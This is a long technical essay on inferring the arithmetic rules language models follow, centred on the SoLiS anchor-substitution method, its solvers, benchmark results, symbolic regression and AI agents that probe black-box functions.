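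A null space also lets one use fewer groups, if one prefers solutions with few terms. In *Inferring biological networks by sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics*, Mangan, Brunton and colleagues (2016) do this for equations that describe enzymes and genes. They multiply out the denominators, as SoLiS does, and look for the null vector with the fewest non-zero coefficients. On simulated data from yeast metabolism, their method picked the seven correct terms for one equation from a library of 3,432.

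The same preference suits arithmetic rules because they are short. A four-operand rule without constants needs at most five terms, while a spurious solution to ten equations will usually need about eleven. Ten groups can therefore be enough in practice, even though they can't determine 32 independent coefficients.

Wrong answers remain a problem for this approach. Mangan and colleagues name noise as one of the two main obstacles to practical use, because it interferes with calculating the null space. *SINDy-PI* (2020) describes a more robust alternative that guesses one term of the equation at a time. For SoLiS, the solver would assume that x2y, for example, belongs to the equation, give it a coefficient of 1 and move it to the other side. This would leave an ordinary fitting problem, in which setting every coefficient to zero is no longer a solution. The solver would repeat this for each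 possible term and keep the best result.

### Rules outside the candidate class

Even perfect answers can't identify a rule that the solver has no way to represent. The three SoLiS solvers have different gaps:

| Rule | Matrix inversion | Search | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 | no | yes | yes |
| 12x1 | yes | no | yes |
| x1x2/60 | yes | no | no |
| x1/(x2 + x3) | yes | yes | no |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | no | no | no |

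The mean of two numbers is the most surprising omission, because it is such a common rule. Its equation is 2y − x1 − x2 = 0. The search doesn't allow the coefficient 2, and matrix inversion fails because the coefficients sum to 0. The annealer would need coefficients of −1/2 for x1 and x2, but it only uses whole numbers. Allowing 2 as a coefficient in the search would fix this omission.

Given 10 and 7, 12 and 5, and 15 and 4, a model that calculates the mean answers 8.5, 8.5 and 9.5. A search among Rainjonneau's eight functions would return x1 − x2, which has the smallest total error, 8.5. For the census numbers, whose mean is 8,968, x1 − x2 gives 3,018. A user who also checks the number of exact matches would see a warning sign, because x1 − x2 matches none of the three answers.

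Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method, SoLiS, can't express a maximum, such as the length of a player's longest touchdown run. The failure begins before the algebra, when SoLiS picks the operands. Suppose a player scored on runs of 45, 20 and 6 yards. Changing the 45 slightly changes the answer, but changing the 20 or the 6 doesn't, so SoLiS counts only the 45 as an operand. It then replaces the 45 with an anchor number no larger than 20, which makes the longest run in the text 20 yards. A model that always finds the longest run correctly will answer 20 every time, and the groups will suggest a constant rule of 20, although the correct answer to the original question is 45.

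Rounding is also outside the class, because a rounded result changes in jumps and a ratio of polynomials doesn't. Sharma and colleagues had a related difficulty with a program for division. Their method found an equation when they treated the program's variables as real numbers, but found none when they treated them as whole numbers. The SoLiS search is less affected because it ranks candidates by total error, and x1/x2 usually still ranks first even when the model rounds its quotients to whole numbers.

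### What order-keeping anchors hide

If every group keeps the original order, with x1 larger than x2, adding more groups cannot distinguish x1 − x2 from |x1 − x2|, or x1 from a rule that picks the larger number.

The choice between x1 − x2 and |x1 − x2| usually doesn't matter for the original question. The census numbers are in the same order as the anchors, so both expressions give 3,018. The choice does matter if someone wants to reuse the rule. In a table of towns' visitor numbers for this year and last year, x1 − x2 is negative for towns that lost visitors, while |x1 − x2| doesn't show whether the number rose or fell. It also matters for checking how the model interpreted the question, because the sign of the difference is part of the answer to "how many more" but not to "how far apart".

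To separate the two rules, some groups must have their numbers in the reverse order, preferably with a question that still makes sense, such as "What is the difference between the two numbers?" A model that follows the absolute difference will then match x1 − x2 on some groups and x2 − x1 on the others. No single equation in SoLiS's class covers both cases, because the relation is y² = (x1 − x2)² and SoLiS has no squared terms. Sharma and colleagues handle a similar case by finding x² = y² and then dividing the data into rows where y = x and rows where y = −x.

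### Choosing anchors that separate the rivals

Random anchors are convenient, but the user knows the candidates in advance and can choose numbers for which they all give different results. *A133568* (Shepherd, 2007) lists the smallest such numbers for functions that use each number at most once. For two operands, these are 2 and 3, which give eight different results. For three, they are 2, 5 and 22, which separate all 89 functions, and for four, they are 2, 5, 22 and 309.

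The 22 is just outside SoLiS's range, but 17, 13 and 7 also work. Calculating all 89 functions for these three numbers gives 89 different results, so one correct and exact answer would identify a three-operand rule without constants. A rounded answer can match more than one function. With x1 = 17, x2 = 13 and x3 = 7, x3/x2 is 0.538 and x2/(x1 + x3) is 0.542, so a model that rounds to two decimal places answers 0.54 for both. For four operands, a number like 309 is too large for easy arithmetic, so it is better to use several groups of small numbers and check that every pair of candidates differs on at least one group.

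Testing a full grid, meaning every combination of the chosen values, guarantees separation without a list of candidates. *Characterizing Arithmetic Read-Once Formulae* (2014) states the lemma behind this: a polynomial that is zero on a whole grid is zero everywhere if each variable takes more values than its highest power. Without division, a rule that uses each operand once contains no powers above 1, so two values per operand are enough. For example, one could ask about all four combinations of 12 or 15 households and 4 or 5 families. Three operands need eight groups and four need 16. With division, the comparison between two rules can contain squares, so each operand needs three values, which makes 9, 27 or 81 groups for two, three or four operands.

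Several well-chosen groups also protect against wrong answers. Bishnoi and colleagues connect the Schwartz–Zippel lemma with error-correcting codes, in which messages differ in enough places that a few errors can't turn one into another. A candidate's results on the six groups can serve as such a message. If all the candidates give different results in every group and two answers are wrong, the true rule still matches four answers, while any other candidate matches at most the two wrong ones. For two operands without constants, avoiding the 30 pairs that cause confusion is enough. If two of the six groups had x2 = 1, multiplication and division would agree on both, and two wrong answers in the other four groups could produce a tie.

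The user can also choose questions one at a time. After a few answers, only some candidates will still be plausible, and the next question should use numbers for which they give different results. If x1x2 and x1/x2 both fit so far because x2 was always 1, a question with x1 = 12 and x2 = 5 will distinguish them.

### Testing the rule on held-out groups

A rule that wins a search over many candidates will tend to fit the groups used to select it, even if it is wrong. A fairer test is to hold some groups out of the search and check whether the winning rule predicts their answers. Mangan and colleagues test their inferred equations this way, on data from starting conditions they did not use for fitting. For the census question, two held-out groups would raise the number of model calls from 46 to 48.

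If a wrong rule agrees with the true one on 10% of pairs, one correct held-out answer exposes it 90% of the time, and two independent ones expose it 99% of the time. A mismatch may also mean that the model answered the new question incorrectly, but a few more questions should show whether the rule or the answer was wrong. Held-out groups also help when the true rule is outside the candidate class. For example, if the model calculates the mean but the returned rule is x1 − x2, that rule would fail on almost every new pair.

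The held-out numbers must include cases where the candidate expressions give different answers. Some groups need their numbers in reverse order to distinguish an absolute difference from a plain difference. Detecting a remainder after division by 1,000 requires larger numbers, on which the model may again make the arithmetic errors that the anchor numbers were meant to avoid.

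## How well does the method work, and does the rule hold for large numbers?

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues tested SoLiS on DROP and on the school word problems in AddSub and MultiArith. For DROP they used, among others, BART, which has about 350 million parameters, and POET-SQL, a version of BART with extra training in numerical reasoning. Both were then trained further on DROP's questions. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had only ten example questions in its prompt. The table gives F1 scores on questions whose answers are numbers. F1 measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the reference answer, and for a single number it is close to the percentage of correct answers.

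| Model and solver | Answers above 1,000 | All numeric answers |
|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 30.4 | 66.4 |
| BART, matrix inversion | 46.4 | 69.3 |
| BART, annealing | 52.8 | 71.7 |
| BART, search | 64.8 | 75.2 |
| POET-SQL alone | 66.8 | 78.4 |
| POET-SQL, search | 76.9 | 81.4 |
| GPT-3 alone | 42.5 | 64.7 |
| GPT-3, search | 59.9 | 68.7 |

The gains are largest for answers above 1,000, where the models' own arithmetic was worst. Search raised BART's score on these answers by 34.4 points (Zhou and colleagues print 30.4, apparently by mistake). Matrix inversion, which a single wrong anchor answer can ruin, gained less than half as much. To save time with GPT-3, Zhou and colleagues made only one substitution per question, so the method inferred each rule from a single group. The score on large answers still rose by 17.4 points. One group is often enough because different simple two-operand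 rules rarely give the same answer.

On the whole DROP benchmark, including questions with text or dates as answers, POET-SQL with SoLiS scored 82.0, below the 87.1 scored by QDGAT, a model designed for DROP.

On the school problems, GPT-3 wrote out its reasoning before answering. Without worked examples in the prompt, SoLiS raised its accuracy from 66.6% to 89.4% on AddSub and from 63.8% to 80.0% on MultiArith. With eight worked examples, the gains shrank to 2.5 and 2.0 points. Difficulty with the original numbers can't explain most of the larger gains, because worked examples alone raised accuracy on AddSub to 88.4% with those same numbers. Part of the benefit may come from voting. SoLiS picks the expression supported by the most groups, using four groups per question on AddSub and ten on MultiArith, and this would help any model that reasons correctly most of the time. Zhou and colleagues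 don't report a fairer comparison, in which GPT-3 would answer the original question equally often and its most common answer would be used.

### Which rules did SoLiS recover?

Zhou and colleagues sorted the expressions that SoLiS recovered from POET-SQL on DROP. Subtractions made up 54%, expressions of the form 100 − x 36%, additions 9%, and combinations such as x1 − (x2 + x3) 0.3%. None of the categories is multiplication or division, so the DROP results test the method almost entirely on sums and differences, although most of the method's algebra handles division.

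The SoLiS paper describes the expressions as "largely consistent with the question intention", but it does not score them against reference expressions. The final answers are an indirect check. Few short expressions give 3,018 for the census numbers by accident, so if SoLiS returns 3,018, it has almost certainly found x1 − x2. BART's score of 64.8 is therefore a rough estimate of how often SoLiS found the intended rule on questions with large answers. It doesn't measure how often SoLiS found the rule BART followed, because when BART misread a question and SoLiS correctly recovered the rule it used, the score counts that as a failure.

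Agreement among the groups can't replace a check against the intended rule. Song (2026), in *Relational Response Fields*, studies sets of related questions whose answers should change in a known way. For example, doubling both operands of a subtraction should double the answer. Song proves that no check of such relations can detect an error that obeys them. A model that adds instead of subtracting answers 17 for 10 and 7, and 34 for 20 and 14, which is perfectly consistent. Detecting the error takes some independently trusted evidence, such as one question with a known answer. (Song calls such evidence an "anchor", which has nothing to do with anchor numbers.)

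### What the gains imply about large numbers

SoLiS can improve a score only when the recovered rule gives a different result from the model's own answer to the original question. On DROP questions with answers above 1,000, the two results must have differed for at least 34 of every 100 questions given to BART, and probably for more, since in some cases they differed and were both wrong. So x1 − x2 may describe well what BART does with numbers up to 20, but the benchmark gains are evidence that it is a poor description of what BART does with 10,477 and 7,459.

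There are two main explanations for this. The model may apply x1 − x2 to numbers of any size but make more errors as they get longer. Alternatively, it may use different procedures for different sizes. For example, it could have memorised that 10 − 7 is 3 but use only a rough estimate and a few digit patterns for 10,477 − 7,459. The recovered rule would then summarise the model's memorised answers for small numbers, and the model would not be following it on large ones.

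These explanations make different predictions. If the model is slipping and is asked for 10,477 − 7,459 many times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, it should give various wrong answers, but give the correct one, 3,018, more often than any of them. A different procedure is more likely to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, although a habit of dropping the leading digit would do so too. Problems should be harder when they have more digits and carries if the model calculates, or when their numbers are rarer in the training data if it remembers.

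The most direct way to test whether the rule holds for large numbers is to recover it again from them. For example, one could collect answers for 20 pairs near 10,000 and check whether x1 − x2 still fits better than any other candidate, with small errors that show no pattern. Zhou and colleagues report no such test. They did give GPT-3 bare expressions to evaluate, and its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. These prompts contained no word problem to misread, so poor evaluation is at least part of the cause. But this result doesn't show whether GPT-3 evaluated long and short numbers in the same way.

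### Evidence for each explanation

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated errors in a model's plan from errors in carrying it out. They took 100 school problems with one- and two-digit numbers and made 50 versions of each at six sizes of number, up to seven digits. For each wrong answer, GPT-4o translated the model's written reasoning into a short program, and a computer ran it. If the program gave the correct answer, the model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number. If not, Shrestha and colleagues counted a logical error. In a manual check of 200 responses, this procedure was right 197 times. The table gives the percentage of responses with each type of error.

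| Model | Logical, 1–2 digits | Logical, 7 digits | Other, 1–2 digits | Other, 7 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

(The o3-mini figures come from only 100 problems per size.)

For every model whose accuracy fell, execution errors increased more than logical errors. GPT-4o fits "right rule, faulty execution" almost perfectly, since its logical errors hardly changed. The smaller models fit it less well. Gemma 2 2B used a wrong plan 14 percentage points more often when the numbers had seven digits, although the right plan doesn't depend on the numbers. But when Shrestha and colleagues drew 48 responses per question from Gemma, at least one had correct logic for 92 of 100 questions with small numbers and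 94 of 100 with seven-digit numbers, so the model could still produce the right plan for most questions.

This suggests another source of SoLiS's gains. Small numbers may make a weak model more likely to choose the right operations as well as calculate correctly. In that case, the recovered rule is better than the one the model would have followed on the original numbers.

When a model writes out its steps, it is easy to see a mistake in carrying them out. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplies 62 by 79. It correctly writes 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, but adds them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. If it had answered in a single pass, only the 4,858 would appear, and we would have to guess what went wrong.

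Cheng and colleagues looked for a separate plan inside Llama 3 8B by activation patching, which replaces an internal value with one from another input. They copied the model's internal state partway through a problem that called for 5 + 3 into a problem that called for 11 − 7. At certain layers, this made 18 a more likely answer, as if the model were adding 11 and 7 instead of subtracting. This suggests that the operation is partly independent of its operands, as one would expect if the model applies one rule to many numbers. But these were simple problems with small numbers, so the experiment doesn't establish that the same happens with 10,477.

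The best evidence that models answer from memory comes from Razeghi and colleagues, who found that older models were more accurate on numbers that were more common in the training data. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) looked for the same pattern in seven Qwen2.5 models, using all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 and counting how often each one occurs in a large collection of web text. The correlation between frequency and correctness fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. Sato concludes that larger models rely less on memory and more on calculation.

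Part of this fall occurs because the larger models are more accurate. The largest model got only 141 products wrong, and with so few errors, even a perfect link between rarity and error would give a correlation of only about 0.2. For the smallest model, which got 4,412 wrong, the maximum possible correlation is about 0.86. As a share of the maximum, the correlation still fell, from 31% to 18%, but much less sharply.

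Sato also thinks that the Qwen2.5 models rely largely on incomplete memorisation for products of numbers between about 15 and 25. That range overlaps with SoLiS's anchor range of 1 to 20, so a rule of x1x2 recovered from one of these models may describe a partly remembered multiplication table, and we should not expect it to hold for larger numbers.

### Does the substitution change the question?

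Replacing the numbers often changes the question in other ways, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. SoLiS replaces only the operands, so the census paragraph ends up describing a county with 10 households, 7 families and 25,764 people. This inconsistency might not affect a model's answer, or the model might treat the 10 as 10,000.

Keeping the operands in order doesn't always keep the question sensible either. One DROP question asks how many more Albanian citizens there were than Bulgarian and Georgian citizens combined. If the Albanians really did outnumber the other two groups together, there are 1,140 ways to choose three different anchor numbers that keep the Albanians largest and the other two groups in their original order. Of these, 525 (46%) make the answer negative. With 12 Albanians, 10 Bulgarians and 8 Georgians, for example, "how many more" has no natural answer.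 A better procedure would discard such sets of numbers, but identifying them requires the rule that SoLiS is meant to recover.

World knowledge can also interfere. Suppose a paragraph gives 1939 and 1945 as the years the Second World War began and ended, and SoLiS changes them to 4 and 15. A model that uses the text answers 11, but one that relies on world knowledge answers 6 whatever the anchor numbers are, so the recovered rule is the constant 6.

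Large substitutes cause a similar problem because they can make a story absurd. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' seven-digit problems, Judy teaches 3,124,213 dance classes every weekday. The absurdity, rather than the length of the numbers, may cause the extra logical errors on such problems. One could separate the two effects by using stories in which both small and large numbers are plausible, such as stories about the populations of villages and countries. Shrestha and colleagues did leave out division problems, to avoid fractions of people, and rejected numbers that made any intermediate result negative.

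A model may also have learned the original problem and its answer during training. If so, changing the numbers makes the problem harder, even when the new numbers are simpler. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) drew attention to this possibility by turning problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, into templates with interchangeable numbers. Models did worse on the new versions. The new numbers were close to the old ones, and models got about 97% to 99% of calculations in this range right, which seemed to rule out arithmetic errors as the main cause of the drop.

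Cheng and colleagues disagree, and argue that such drops may come mainly from arithmetic errors. Their evidence concerns answers without written steps, where models calculate much less accurately. Even at 98% accuracy per calculation, though, a model would get a problem with four calculations right only 92% of the time. The original problems need the same number of calculations, so these errors can explain a drop only if the new numbers are somewhat harder to calculate with.

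Shrestha and colleagues compared logical errors alone. When they replaced the original numbers with others of the same length, logical errors rose by about 6 points for Gemma 2 2B, about 4 for Mistral 7B and only about 1 for GPT-4o, and fell by about 2 for two other models. Differences this small are weak evidence of memorisation, because the comparison rests on 100 original questions and each one counts for a full point. Another hint of memorisation is that o3-mini used fewer tokens on the original problems (253 on average) than on the versions with new numbers of the same length (288), possibly because the originals needed less reasoning.

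To measure the effect of a substitution, one should change one thing at a time. In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) treated the wording, the operands and the operations as separate causes of a model's answer and intervened on each. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a thesis that presents the same framework, describes the aim as comparing what causes a model's answers with what causes a human's. A good model should be robust, so that it keeps its answer when only irrelevant details change, and sensitive, so that it changes its answer when the correct result changes. Among the GPT models of the time, Stolfo and colleagues found that the 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 were far more robust and sensitive than the smaller ones, although robustness did not rise steadily with size.

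The same idea gives a check for SoLiS. Replacing 10 and 7 with 12 and 9 changes both operands but leaves the difference at 3. If the answer changes, it depends on the numbers in some way that x1 − x2 doesn't capture. A second check is to keep the anchor numbers and reword the question. If either change often alters the result, the recovered rule depends on accidental features of the altered question and is unlikely to apply to the original.

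### Arithmetic in late 2026

SoLiS relied on 2022 models being good with numbers up to 20 and bad with numbers in the thousands. Both limits have since moved. Sato measures the lower limit with the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model makes no mistakes. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. GPT-5.2, told to answer with only the integer, got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right. It failed at the next size, answering 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82, so its horizon is 126.

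The horizon is a strict and unstable measure, because a single error on a small product can lower it drastically. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. The horizon also depends on the wording of the prompt, and for the 14-billion-parameter model it varied between 26 and 43 across five prompts. A model may therefore still multiply numbers below its horizon incorrectly inside a word problem.

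Single-pass arithmetic has improved quickly since GPT-5.2. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that GPT-5.2 got 33.2% of four-digit products right without written steps, while GPT-5.5 got 98.5%. GPT-5.5's horizon may well be far beyond 126, but average accuracy can't confirm this because it doesn't show where the first mistake occurs.

Models that can write out their working now handle much longer numbers. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, has seven multiplication problems of increasing length, the longest with two nine-digit numbers. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each solved all seven on all five attempts. A year earlier, no model was marked correct on the longest problem, but the program that checked the answers had rounded the correct result, so it may have marked a right answer wrong.

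*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports a larger comparison, run on October 31, 2026, that tested three models on 220 problems with written reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right, up to 20 digits by 20 digits, and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The original reason for replacing large numbers therefore no longer applies to ordinary questions.

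### Can tests on small numbers ever be enough?

Mohsenvand also shows what it would take for a limited set of tests to guarantee correct answers at every length. His system uses a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, trained to do single steps of pencil-and-paper arithmetic. In a long addition, ordinary software gives the model two digits and a carry for one column at a time. The model returns the digit to write down and the next carry, and the software moves to the next column. No other information passes from one step to the next.

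Addition needs only 242 views of this kind, and all the operations together need 2,446, so Mohsenvand could test every one. He proves that if the model is right on all of them and the software that presents the columns is correct, the model's results are right for numbers of any length. In this case, small tests are enough to establish how the model handles large numbers, because they cover every step a large problem can contain.

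The guarantee fails if each step can also depend on the text of earlier steps, as it does when a language model reasons in writing. For any finite set of tests, Mohsenvand constructs a possible model that passes all of them and then makes a mistake on a longer problem. Anchor answers are also a finite set of tests, and SoLiS has no equivalent of the single column. The answers for 10 and 7 or 12 and 5 therefore don't show that the network would use the same steps for 10,477 and 7,459. To claim that the rule describes how the model handles large numbers, we have to make an assumption about the model's mechanism that anchor answers alone can't justify. Using the rule to calculate the correct answer doesn't require that assumption, because ordinary software does the arithmetic.

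### Choosing anchors for current models

Models that are better at arithmetic can handle larger anchor numbers, which make it less likely that two different rules give the same answer by coincidence. If the difference between two rules is a polynomial of degree 2, they agree at most 10% of the time with numbers up to 20, and at most 1.6% of the time with numbers up to 126. Larger anchors also make the questions more believable, since a village with 104 households and 74 families is less odd than a county with 10 and 7.

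But when a model multiplies three numbers one after another, the intermediate result must also stay within the horizon, so a horizon of 126 for products of two numbers doesn't make every anchor up to 126 safe. Anchors of 20 are too large, since 20 × 20 = 400, and all three anchors would have to be no larger than 11 to guarantee an intermediate result below 126. For small models, SoLiS's range may be too wide even with two operands. Qwen2.5-3B had horizons between 9 and 15, depending on the prompt. It makes sense to measure the horizon with several wordings and use the lowest, as Sato recommends for safety-critical uses, and then try some anchors in the actual question.

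Using larger anchors may also matter less than using more groups. Widening the anchor range for GPT-3 made Zhou and colleagues' results slightly worse, while adding groups improved them considerably, especially with four operands.

SoLiS is now of little use for getting correct answers. It makes 46 calls for the census question, whereas a current model can reason in writing, run code or state an equation for a calculator, usually in a single call.

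Calculators also make the rule harder to interpret. Sato points out that a model with access to one may still work out small products itself, and sometimes get them wrong. The network might then produce the answers for 10 and 7, and the calculator the answer for 10,477 and 7,459. The rule x1 − x2 would correctly describe the answers at both sizes, even though the system uses different procedures for small and large numbers.

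## Can rules beyond the four basic operations be recovered?

Zhou and colleagues' search considers only expressions built from the four basic operations, so it can't return a maximum, a remainder or a square root. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits a table of inputs and outputs. It doesn't have this limit because the user chooses which operations the formula may contain.

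### Searching over expression trees

A symbolic regression program stores each formula as a tree. The tree for (x1 + x2)/2 has a division sign at its root. One branch ends in 2 and the other leads to a plus sign, which branches into x1 and x2, so the tree has five parts. A typical program starts with random trees, changes parts of them, swaps branches between them and keeps the trees that fit the data best. It also adjusts constants such as the 2.

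The number of possible trees grows very quickly with their size. Three variables, a constant, two operations on pairs of numbers and four functions of a single number can form more than 100 quadrillion trees of up to 20 parts, without counting the different values the constant could take. Many of these trees are equivalent, but there are still far too many to test one by one, which is how SoLiS tests its list, so the program may miss the best formula.

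A longer formula can almost always fit better. In the earlier example with one slip, x1 − x2 has three parts and a total error of 1, while 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 − 8.5 has nine parts and no error. Programs therefore weigh fit against length, for instance by measuring how much the error falls for each part added. The formula will fit the model's slips if the penalty for length is too small, and will lose terms that belong to the rule if it is too large.

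With enough exact data, a very long fitted formula can be simplified to the short one that generated the data. In one example from *MorphingNet* (2026), a simplification step reduced a formula with 92 operations and 1,478 constants to the original 6 operations and 9 constants. This step recovered the original formula in 96 of the 104 cases where the program had the necessary functions. But those data sets had between 1,000 and a million rows, while a language model supplies one row per call and sometimes makes mistakes.

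More data doesn't always help either. For whole numbers, sin(πx1) is always zero, so x1 − x2 + sin(πx1) fits every group that x1 − x2 fits. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which limited such coincidences among the basic operations, applies only to polynomials. Only the preference for short formulas favours x1 − x2 here.

The choice of program also matters. *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor* (2025) compares several programs on one formula, a multiple of x1 plus an arctangent of x0. Most returned different formulas, and five left out x1. The example was chosen to showcase a new method, the only one that got the formula right, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

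### A network without a stable formula

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used symbolic regression to test whether a neural network had learned a law of physics. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, but its tokens stood for the coordinates of planets and stars instead of text. It was trained only on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new systems.

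The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, which makes the force between two bodies proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them (m1m2/r²). To test whether the network had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) to output the size of the force at each moment. The new training data came from 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two moments from each of 1,000 test systems. Within a system only the distance changes, so a network that had learned the law should need only two known forces to calculate the rest.

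Vafa and colleagues then took the network's predictions for 1,000 random points from the test systems and gave them to PySR, a symbolic regression program, along with the true masses and distances. PySR could use addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and reciprocals, in formulas of up to 20 parts. Newton's law needs only about ten. They repeated this with five samples and got five formulas:

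| Sample | Fitted formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m2) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m1)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law. No formula contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. The simulated planets have masses of at most 0.001 in the units used, so either the second or the fifth formula is practically a constant, depending on which of m1 and m2 is the planet.

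On their own, these results might only mean that PySR can't find the law from 1,000 points with these settings. As a control, Vafa and colleagues built an "oracle", a simple predictor that is given the true masses, positions and velocities and estimates each force from the two most similar known cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions for the same points in all five samples, so the settings and the amount of data were adequate.

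The control doesn't rule out, though, that the network follows Newton's law with errors large enough to hide it from PySR. One could test this by adding errors of the same size to the true forces and checking whether PySR still finds the law, but Vafa and colleagues don't report such a test.

There may have been no compact law to find, which is a simpler explanation than their conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and were random draws from the same test systems, so PySR was fitting the same function each time. If a short formula described that function well, PySR should have selected it for most samples, as it selected Newton's law with the oracle. The instability suggests that many poor formulas fit about equally well, and that small differences between samples determined which one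 PySR selected.

There may still be a compact rule in terms of other quantities. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained their own transformers on simplified orbits. When a network was given only the last two positions, they could recover the gravitational force from its internal values almost exactly. When it was given 100 positions, they recovered the force less accurately but the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly. The second network seems to predict by continuing a curve, as Kepler might have done, without needing Newton's law. Because these were new networks, the finding doesn't establish what the original one did.

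The same difficulty could arise in arithmetic. A model that adds column by column and drops every carry follows a short rule about digits, but its answers have no short formula in x1 and x2. A search limited to formulas in x1 and x2 would return something complicated and unstable, and the model's mistakes would be a better clue to its rule.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three text models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit with the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcomes", and had to predict the rest. Most predictions were poor. The fitted formulas were simpler than the orbit network's, but this may be because the test covered only five solar systems.

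### Letting an AI system do the probing

An AI system can also run the whole investigation, choosing the inputs, reading the outputs and proposing a rule in words or code. Any rule the system can write down is then a candidate.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) describes an early benchmark of this kind. It includes 1,000 numeric functions of one variable, such as straight lines, waves and square roots, some with added noise or a short interval of random values. Models could run each function on inputs of their choice, then had to write code that imitated it. GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of the functions and GPT-3.5 on 12%. Llama 2 succeeded on at most 1% and often made up outputs instead of running the function.

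In one typical failure, GPT-4 had to identify a smooth step function that falls from 9.7 to 0.7, mostly between inputs of 4 and 8. It tested every whole number from −50 to 50, and its data included outputs of 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7, but its final description put the fall between −6 and 0. This answer would still pass the benchmark, which requires the mean squared error divided by the function's mean square to be below 0.1. GPT-4's code scores about 0.04 because the misplaced step affects only a small part of the range from −128 to 128. Passing the benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that the model found the right rule.

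Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, compared given data with self-chosen questions. They asked GPT-4o to work out three types of hidden system:

- short programs that process lists of numbers
- rules that generate strings, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs
- an equation from economics for the value of a basket of goods, whose weights and exponent GPT-4o had to infer from comparisons between baskets

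GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten random examples. A Bayesian program, which weighs possible rules by their prior plausibility and fit to the data, kept improving up to 100 examples. GPT-4o did better on all three tasks when it could ask up to 50 questions of its own after seeing ten random examples. When it analysed the data freely between questions, it reached about 51% of the maximum score on programs, 35% on strings and 38% on the equation.

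Better data explains only part of this gain. When Geng and colleagues gave the same questions and answers to another run of GPT-4o, which had not chosen the questions, it scored lower. Llama 3.3 70B also did worse with GPT-4o's questions than with its own. Proposing and testing hypotheses seems to help a model more than reading someone else's results.

Geng and colleagues also examined, for each task, 20 failures with random examples. Of these, 17 on programs involved needlessly complicated hypotheses, and 16 on the equation came from overlooking the data.

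*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) used the task closest to recovering an arithmetic rule. Models chose values for three to five variables, saw the result and had to find the formula, which used only the four basic operations. GPT-4o found 16% of the 174 formulas without worked examples and 20% with three. Without guidance or examples, only about 22% of the models' experiments changed a single variable, which made it hard to tell what had caused a change in the result. Some models also kept proposing a formula they had already tried. Knežević and colleagues then told the models to change one variable at a time and had software check each guess, but no model found more than 29% of the formulas.

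Ordinary software would do far better on the smallest of these problems. If a formula uses three variables once each, its exact answer when they are 17, 13 and 7 is enough to identify it from a complete list of possible formulas. The models in this experiment were old and had no tools. A current model with a computer could write a program to search the list.

Newer systems can handle much harder black boxes, though not reliably. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), AI agents had to rebuild digital circuits by sending signals to their pins. Claude Opus 5.5 fully succeeded in 21 of 54 trials and GPT-6 Astra in 20.

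Some of the old failures persist in smaller models. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on NewtonBench, where a model experiments to discover altered laws of physics. The model's most common error was to make claims that its data didn't support, as GPT-4 did with the misplaced step. In about a quarter of the failures, it acknowledged evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. Yu and colleagues had models record every hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, and review the record before answering. This raised accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9% relative to the best alternative method.

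### Choosing questions by calculation

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) recovers Python functions from examples, using a language model to suggest candidate programs and ordinary software to choose which inputs to test. The language model writes a set of programs that might fit the first few examples. The software runs them all on a fixed set of inputs, groups the programs that behave identically, and weights each group by the probability the language model assigns to its programs. It then requests the correct output for the input expected to reduce uncertainty most, and discards every program that predicted a different output. When one group holds more than half the weight, the software returns a program from it.

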